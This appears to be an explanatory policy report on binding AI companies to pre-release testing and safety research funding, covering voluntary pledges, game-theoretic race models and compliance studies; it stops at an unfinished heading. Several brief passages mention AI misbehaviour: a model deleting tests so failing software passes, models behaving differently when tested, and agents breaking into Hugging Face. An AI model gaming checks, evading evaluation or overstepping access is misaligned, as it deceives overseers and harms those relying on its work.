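# Should AI companies be bound to test models before release and to fund interpretability and alignment research?

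## What are AI companies being asked to commit to?

For most of the history of general-purpose AI, companies have decided for themselves how thoroughly to test a new model before release and how much to spend on finding out how it works. Many researchers, campaigners and legislators now want to limit that freedom. At its simplest, their demand is that companies test the most capable models for serious dangers before releasing them and fund research on understanding those models and making them act as intended, and that someone enforce both duties.

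The dispute is mostly about enforcement. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and outside auditing as measures that large developers and safety advocates both already support. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Liccardo's colleague Josh Gottheimer described the central disagreement as one between mandatory and voluntary safeguards, and supported mandatory government reviews.

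A promise to do research is also much harder to check than a promise to test models, because research has no set moment when it must be done. Tests are due before a model's release, and by then the company has either run them or not.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company first offered to a handful of partners in 2026. A program that only sorts spam doesn't qualify because it isn't general-purpose. Since the standard for "most capable" shifts with every release, several US laws and bills instead cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer is the company that trains the model. A bank that builds a customer-service bot on another company's model is not the developer, so the duties in question would mostly not apply to it.

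A pre-deployment evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, run before release. A tester might give the model a replica of a company network with known weaknesses and see how far it breaks in without help. The result depends a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities, since better tools and more attempts can reveal abilities that a quick test misses. Red-teaming, a common term in official texts, means testing in which people play the attacker. The phrase "before release" is ambiguous because developers often use a new model inside the company first. A rule about public releases does not cover this internal deployment.

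Models can be tested by their developer or by an independent evaluator, a body outside the company that tests its models or audits its compliance. Some governments run such bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. CAISI was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, but this report uses the old abbreviation because most of the relevant documents predate the change.

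Interpretability is narrower than explainability, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Explainability is the aim of giving people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs, whether or not anyone looks inside the system. A lender that tells an applicant "your income is too low for this sum" has offered an explanation. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. For example, a researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a model handles questions about explosives, suppress it, and see whether the answers change. The distinction matters because a chatbot can give a fluent account of its own answer that does not match the computation that produced it.

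A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, and alignment research aims to produce such models. If a programmer asks a model to make a failing piece of software pass its tests, an aligned model fixes the software, while a misaligned one might delete the tests, which follows the request literally but leaves the software broken.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when they are reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, is an example. In such a framework, a company might commit that if tests show its model gives an amateur real help in making a pathogen, it will hold the model back until specified safeguards work.

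### Degrees of bindingness

An AI company's commitments can range from internal policies, which are the least binding, to rules that can block a product. A safety framework starts out as an internal policy, and the managers who wrote it can rewrite it.

Nobody can take a company to court simply for breaking a public pledge, but journalists can compare the company's conduct with what it promised, and a government that brokered the pledge has some reason to care. Testing by CAISI has relied on this kind of commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to it before any formal federal framework existed, as the law firm Taft noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

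Breaking a commitment has a definite consequence once the commitment is in a contract. For example, a government department could buy access to a model on condition that an independent evaluator tests each new version, and stop paying if the developer skips a test. But only the department could enforce the condition, and it could also waive it.

A statute with penalties binds every developer within its scope, including those that would never have signed a voluntary commitment. Its weakness is that a fine usually comes after the breach, when the model may already be in use.

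The strictest arrangement lets an outside body block a release, as US regulators can keep a new drug off the market until they are satisfied with the trials. A bill that Gottheimer introduced in November 2026 would work this way. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model. The developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

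A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can directly enforce, while a binding commitment is a duty that carries a legal or contractual penalty if breached.

Formal requirements can differ from what happens in practice, though, and US policy in 2026 is hard to classify. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a framework under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a clause against reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the framework amounts to a public pledge at most.

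Six weeks later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could have the newest models. It cited two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Officials finalized the framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) was describing the arrangement as de facto licensing. If that description is right, developers faced the tightest degree of control without the published criteria that a statute would normally supply.

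### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The first broad set of promises came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Officials presented them as a first step towards meeting an existing obligation. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release.

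There were eight commitments, and the full list is in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The first concerns testing. Companies promised internal and external red-teaming, with independent experts involved, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promised to give significant attention, where relevant, to a list of dangers:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
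- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Under the sixth commitment they would publish reports on significant new releases, including the safety evaluations they had carried out.

The research promise is looser, with no sum, share of staff or date attached to any part of it. The seventh commitment is to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", and its examples are bias, discrimination and privacy. The supporting text adds that companies "commit generally" to advancing AI safety research. Interpretability comes up once, under the red-teaming commitment, where companies agree to advance ongoing safety research, "including on the interpretability of AI systems' decision-making processes".

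The White House list limits the promises to models more powerful overall than the most advanced one the same company already has. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, quote a different wording from the July announcement, "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under that wording, a company some way behind the leaders could release its best model yet without having promised to test it, whereas the White House list would cover that release. Neither wording covers a smaller or cheaper model that is no more capable than the company's existing best.

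The larger gap was that the text did not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out. A company could therefore keep its promise to test a model even if it found something alarming and released the model anyway. The companies had not said whether senior managers must see the results before deciding, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that further training might change. They had also not settled who would audit them or hold them to account, Fortune (2023) reported on the day.

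In November 2023, at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, several firms agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 at a second summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all seven companies from July 2023 among the signatories, as well as Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025.

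The Seoul signatories tried to close the gap that Ee and O'Brien had described. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, a company first sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It then assesses how close each frontier model comes to them before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, and it continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below them. If no safeguard can achieve this, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This goes further than a promise to delay a release because it also covers development.

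Each company, however, sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether its own model has crossed them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the agreement, said in the same announcement that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The American companies had similarly said in 2023 that they intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

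### Which words can an outsider check?

A fair test of a promise's wording is whether two outsiders with no access to the company's files could agree on whether the company kept it. Some of the main promises do much better on this test than others.

| Promise | Year | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France | 2024 | Yes. The document is there on the day or it is not. |
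| Explain how the company chose its thresholds, with specific examples | 2024 | Yes, by reading the framework, though the explanation may be a poor one. |
| Publish a report on every significant new model within scope | 2023 | Mostly. The company judges what is significant. |
| Red-team all major public releases within scope | 2023 | In part. A report can show that testing took place, but rarely how hard the testers tried. |
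| Withhold a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | 2024 | Only if the threshold is specific and the company publishes its assessment. |
| Advance safety research, including on interpretability | 2023 | Barely. A single paper would arguably do. |
| "Prioritize research on societal risks" | 2023 and 2024 | No. There is no baseline and no amount. |

The commitments adopted most easily are those to publish something. Those that directly affect whether a dangerous model is released depend on the company's own judgment, and they tend to be the ones with hedges. The Seoul text uses "as appropriate" four times, to qualify commitments on assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, government input into thresholds, and sharing non-public information with governments. A developer could fully comply by publishing its framework on time with a threshold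 so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, since they added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not specify who should be able to assess this.

Some of this vagueness is defensible. The 2023 signatories described safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a test fixed in that year's text would probably have become outdated. OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised the Seoul commitments for their emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. But uncertainty about testing methods does not explain why a company could not have said who would see the results or how much it would spend on research.

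The Seoul text covers research in less detail than the 2023 document. Interpretability, mentioned once in 2023, is absent from it, and neither document uses the word "alignment". The closest commitment in the Seoul text is a promise to "continually invest" in the ability to assess and reduce risks, which could include alignment research but does not require it. Campaigners for binding commitments can therefore often take testing commitments that companies have already signed and ask for a penalty to back them, but they would first have to write most of the research commitments.

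### The position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026 the United States had no federal law requiring developers to test frontier models before release or to fund interpretability or alignment research. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills, one of them only a discussion draft. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but it was unclear what they would do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws, and the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. Beyond those laws, companies' commitments are still largely voluntary pledges, including a White House accord of September 2026 that Trump called "morally binding" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force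 the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). On 4 October Trump set up a task force to recommend how the government should oversee AI. It has 120 days to report, until the beginning of February 2027.

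## Why do advocates say that promises are not enough?

The argument for binding commitments does not need AI companies to be reckless or dishonest. It has four premises:

1. Part of the harm a dangerous model can do falls on people outside the company that built it.
2. Developers know more about their models than anyone who could check them.
3. Rivalry punishes whichever company tests longest.
4. A company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes costly.

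If all four hold, companies will test less than the public would want even when their managers mean well, and pledges will not close the gap. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out most of this reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI and before ChatGPT existed.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose, hypothetically, that a test costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. On average the test prevents $100 million in harm (0.001 × $100 billion), twice its cost, so society should want someone to run it. But the decision belongs to the company, and a company that considers only its own finances counts only the losses it would bear. If it would bear a fifth of the harm, the test saves it $20 million on average, less than the $50 million cost, so it skips the test.

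A company worth $20 billion cannot lose more than $20 billion, whatever a court orders it to pay, and Askell and colleagues point out that this cap gives companies a reason to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Many victims will also never have dealt with the company. Askell and colleagues compare this to a fault in a car's brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that no court could hold one firm responsible for them.

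The result depends heavily on how much the test reduces the chance of disaster. With the other numbers unchanged, society gains if the test cuts that chance by more than 0.05 percentage points, and the company gains if the cut is more than 0.25. Public and private interests conflict only between those two figures. Below 0.05, a law requiring the test would waste money, and above 0.25, the company would run the test anyway. Nobody has a reliable estimate of where real tests fall, so the premise supports the claim that companies will tend to test too little, but it cannot show that any particular test is worth requiring.

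People in companies may also care about harm to strangers. Askell and colleagues treat firms as pure profit-seekers only to analyse a worst case, and say they don't find the assumption plausible. In the example above, managers would run the test if they counted a dollar of loss to an outsider as about 38 cents of loss to the company. That is a modest amount of altruism, but they would have to keep it up despite pressure from investors and rivals.

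### What developers know and outsiders don't

A hospital choosing between two models cannot easily tell which developer tested more carefully. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information seldom gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. When a developer lets outside assessors see confidential material, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence when they test, what they examine and what they publish.

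A cautious developer pays for months of testing, while a careless one can make similar claims at much lower cost. Buyers see two similar documents, so the market is less able to reward care. Brundage and colleagues add that safety staff may face pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet its launch date.

If companies published everything, they would reveal legitimate trade secrets and details that would help attackers get round a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditors who see the confidential material and publish only their conclusions, as accountants do with company finances.

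But developers' superior knowledge has limits. Askell and colleagues noted that companies may misjudge their own systems, because neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures are hard to predict. An overconfident developer can release a dangerous model without hiding anything, and an auditor who reads every internal document will find only the same overconfidence. A fresh test by someone with different expertise helps in that case. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. Outsiders sometimes know things that the developer does not, which supports independent testing even though it counts against the premise as stated.

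### The race between developers

In a hypothetical case, two companies, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each can test thoroughly or skip the tests and launch sooner. The table shows the value of each outcome to A and then to B, in arbitrary units.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. So A does better by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

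With a penalty of 2 for skipping, A gets 2 if it skips and 3 if it tests when B tests. When B skips, A gets 0 if it skips and 1 if it tests. Testing is now better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, provided the company is certain to pay it. If a regulator catches only half of the companies that skip, a penalty of 2 averages out to 1, and a company does equally well by testing or skipping. Enforcement therefore needs either inspectors who can tell whether a company tested or fines large enough to make up for the companies that aren't caught.

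Trust between the companies would not help in this game. Askell and colleagues give a general formula in which a company weighs each outcome by how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate, and they list greater trust as one of five things that make cooperation more likely. The other four concern payoffs:

- a larger gain when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
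- a smaller gain for a company that takes advantage of others' restraint
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates

With the payoffs in the table, A does better by exactly 1 if it skips testing, however confident it is that B will test, so testing becomes A's better choice only if someone changes the payoffs.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a fuller model, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing.

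When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

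With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. In this model, a disaster is the worst possible outcome for the team that causes it, so the danger comes from rivalry alone and would remain even if developers bore the full consequences of their mistakes.

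One of the model's results complicates the case for transparency. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A law that made companies publish capability test results would give rivals this information, whereas confidential reports to a regulator would not. Still, Armstrong and colleagues modelled knowledge of rivals' capabilities, and knowledge of their precautions could well have the opposite effect, because a company that can see its rival testing has less reason to fear that it is the only one doing so.

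The model also has a single finish line and a single winner. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be an endless race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. They also accept that coming second can have advantages, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being first brings little benefit, companies have little reason to race. They describe their analysis as covering more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

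### What would stop the race without a new law?

Several things could, and the two-firm game shows how large each would have to be.

Customers might pay more for tested models. If that added 2 to the payoff for testing, a company that tests would get 5 rather than 4 when its rival tests, and 3 rather than 2 when its rival doesn't, so both companies would test without any penalty. Brundage and colleagues hope audits will have this effect, particularly when the buyers are governments or regulated industries. But customers can only reward testing they can verify, and they care mainly about harm to themselves. A bank might pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its data, but not for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

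Existing liability law might be enough. A company that expects to pay more in damages than it gains by skipping a test has the same reason to run it as one that faces a fine. Liability works better for ordinary harms, which a court can trace and the company can pay for, than for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

Repetition helps too. Companies release models repeatedly, so each can test until the other skips testing, and then skip it too. With the payoffs in the table, this arrangement holds if each company can see what the other did and values the next round at least half as much as the current one. Askell and colleagues therefore say that one-shot games are likely to make the outlook seem too gloomy. But they warn that very rapid progress would make the real situation more like a one-shot game, because a company that got far enough ahead would no longer need to worry about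 retaliation.

A rival beyond the law's reach causes a different problem. Suppose the penalty of 2 applies to A but not to B. B skips testing and now gets 4. A still tests, because 1 is better than 0, but it got 2 before the law existed. The law has made A test its model, but it has also helped B win customers with an untested one. If enough customers switch to B, the public may be no safer than before. Opponents of regulation usually have Chinese developers in mind as the example of such a rival.

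These exceptions show that the race is not inevitable. Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they generally do not cut safety to beat each other to market. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive to sell. AI companies appear to face weaker versions of the same three pressures.

### How long does a promise last?

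A company that skips a test it publicly pledged to run faces no fine, but it may lose some of its reputation. In the two-firm game, a pledge would be enough if that loss were greater than 1. Whether pledges are enough therefore depends on how much companies lose by breaking them.

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company made this commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that moved away from such hard commitments. Its main justification was that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so restraint by any one of them is a collective action problem. This is the same reasoning as in the two-firm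 game.

Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments, so it did not break its word. But a promise that lapses when rivals don't match it gives the least protection in a race, when the public would most want it to hold.

Companies' views on regulation have also changed. In March 2025, Axios reported that top AI companies' message had shifted from pleas for regulation to growth and beating China, in an article centred on an interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Eighteen months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI repository Hugging Face, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". On the same day, OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills, including some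 it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Advocates of regulation will prefer the second change to the first, but a position that changed this much in eighteen months could change back.

A new Congress can repeal a law, and an agency can decline to enforce it, but a repeal happens in public and releases every company at once. With a pledge, the first company to leave gains an advantage over those that stay, so each has a reason to leave before the others do.

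### Why tests alone would not be enough

The argument so far supports a duty to test. Advocates usually want research on interpretability and alignment too, because the decision to release a model depends on how it will behave later, and a test shows only how it behaved on one occasion.

Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a model and it never does anything dangerous. They can be about 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that it fails in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000. If the public has 100 million conversations with it a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones, which is doubtful when some users are trying hard to make the model misbehave.

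Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that evaluations can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a task in testing may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further training. It may also behave differently when it is being tested. So anyone who relies on tests alone has to leave a large margin for error and hold back models that may be harmless. Better methods would allow smaller margins, which gives developers a commercial reason to want the research too.

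Interpretability might help by showing why a model behaved well. If researchers could establish that a model refused to help with a pathogen because it recognised the danger, and not just because it reacted to particular words in the prompt, they would have grounds for expecting it to refuse a reworded request. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers could so far test large models only by trial and error, and needed to learn to understand their inner workings. They called on major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, including interpretability research.

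The harm-to-outsiders premise also applies to research. When a company funds an alignment discovery and publishes it, its rivals benefit without paying, so each company has a reason to wait for another to do the work. The incentive to wait is weaker for research that improves the company's own products, since customers also want models that do what they ask. The game is less useful here because a penalty requires a clear breach, and neglected research is harder to spot than a skipped test. Funding also does not guarantee results, and Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve the basic problems in time.

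### Who makes the argument?

Bengio and 24 other researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, wanted mandatory risk assessments with enforceable consequences. They thought developers should carry the burden of proof and have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks stay within acceptable limits. Government experts and outside auditors would then examine the safety case.

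The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, concentrates on audits. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, supports requiring them for all frontier developers. She told reporters that oversight was getting harder as models became more powerful, and that it was "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). These groups overlap a good deal. Brundage helped write both the 2019 paper on cooperation and the 2026 paper on audits, which also lists Bengio, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

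The argument has supporters in both parties in Congress. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced his bill for reviews by the National Security Agency with Mike Lawler, a Republican. Gottheimer said the bill was about making sure that the US could "win the race the right way", not about stopping AI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would require developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits overseen by the Commerce Department, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The draft would also suspend state laws on AI models for three years.

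Advocates disagree about who should do the checking. MeriTalk reported that Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise or move quickly enough. Both could be right, since testing whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may need classified knowledge, while checking how a company makes decisions does not. NDTV reported that critics close to the White House suspect companies that join the advocates of wanting rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

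### The case for pledges

Companies can make pledges faster than Congress passes laws. Seven companies made the White House commitments eight months after ChatGPT appeared, and more than three years later Congress had not passed an equivalent law. During that time, the alternative to a pledge was usually no rule at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that companies should develop safety measures without waiting for legislation, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*.

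Promises are also easier to change than laws. Altman said that the companies' earlier frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, and that faster progress now required new tools for the development stage. OpenAI says it now writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. A law passed in 2023 would probably have focused on release too, and Congress would now have to amend it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier law, describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

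Askell and colleagues warned that bad regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public, and that regulators who can't judge how dangerous a system is may be too strict or too lenient. Companies know more about their models than regulators do, which is one reason to let them work out the methods first.

This is a good argument against writing detailed test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one against a law that imposes the duty and leaves the method open. California's law takes roughly that approach. It lets companies design their own risk management, but makes them disclose the evidence behind it and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. Bengio and colleagues suggested another way to keep a law flexible, with requirements that take effect when AI reaches set capabilities and relax if progress slows.

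Pledges can also serve as prototypes for law. Anthropic (2026) says that risk governance should be "exportable", meaning that others should be able to adopt it. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments, like those in safety frameworks, until regulations were ready. Regulators could then use the best commitments to set standards for everyone. The Center for AI Safety welcomed the White House commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, hoping they would lead to binding ones. A year later, people who liked the pledges gave similar reasons in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, although companies had kept them unevenly.

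Defending pledges as prototypes justifies them only for now. Showing that they could suffice permanently would require an example of an industry that has policed itself successfully without a regulator. Askell and colleagues discuss two candidates. The American chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this is likely partly because, unlike Responsible Care, it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

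## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The record is mixed. The leading developers have published much of what they promised, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work after their models misbehaved. But several companies failed to publish a document they had promised, and four of the largest weakened or withdrew promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

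Whether a company followed its written policy is a separate question from how good the policy is. A company can fully comply with a vague policy while doing very little, or write a demanding policy and ignore it.

### The White House promises of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, then searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. For instance, the red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether the company tested its models internally, whether it brought in outside testers, and whether the tests covered all the dangers on the White House list. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations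 of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the list. They were also the only two with agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, examine their models directly. But all 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also helps to sell it.

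Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores: three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, which makes 8 out of a possible 48.)

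The study's main limitation is that it gave a company zero for keeping a promise but publishing nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting included a general promise to publish, so silence on the others was not a breach. A company might run an excellent programme against insider theft and keep it secret because the details could help a thief. The 17% therefore measures what companies disclosed about security, and actual compliance could be much higher. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

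Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the 16 passed automatically because they don't make models that produce either. Where a promise was vague, one constructive step was enough to pass. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promise to advance AI safety research was also vague, so a pass is almost no evidence of how much research a company did.

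Scores also varied widely between companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of frontier models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applies to them. The 74% figure is more relevant than the overall average to a debate about frontier developers.

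None of this shows that the pledges changed what companies did. A company that would have red-teamed its models anyway gets the same score as one that started because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to make the effect of the pledges clearer.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The easiest Seoul promise to check was the one to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from twelve companies and listed six other signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

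Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A company earns less for writing that it "may consider" a step than for writing that it will take it.

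Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A framework could, for example, rule out any release with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people, but the frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The criteria call for safeguards against people losing control of a model, but most frameworks describe open research questions instead.

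These are harsh standards for a young field. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their procedures over decades, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural at this stage. So they also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion, which was 54%, three times the median. That is a fairer standard, because every part of it already exists in some company's policy. The gap was widest for governance, which includes steps that require no scientific breakthrough, such as naming an executive responsible for risk. The best existing answers would score 75% there, while the median company scored 20%.

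The third-place score of 24% for G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, calls for some caution because SaferAI helped to write the company's framework.

The ratings also assess only what each framework says. A company can score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything, and the ratings don't show whether it follows its policy. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of how policy and practice can differ. Its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left out the thresholds.

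xAI broke one promise and removed another before it took effect. Outsiders could spot both because the draft was public and specific, and a vaguer draft would have given them less to catch.

### Grades for overall conduct

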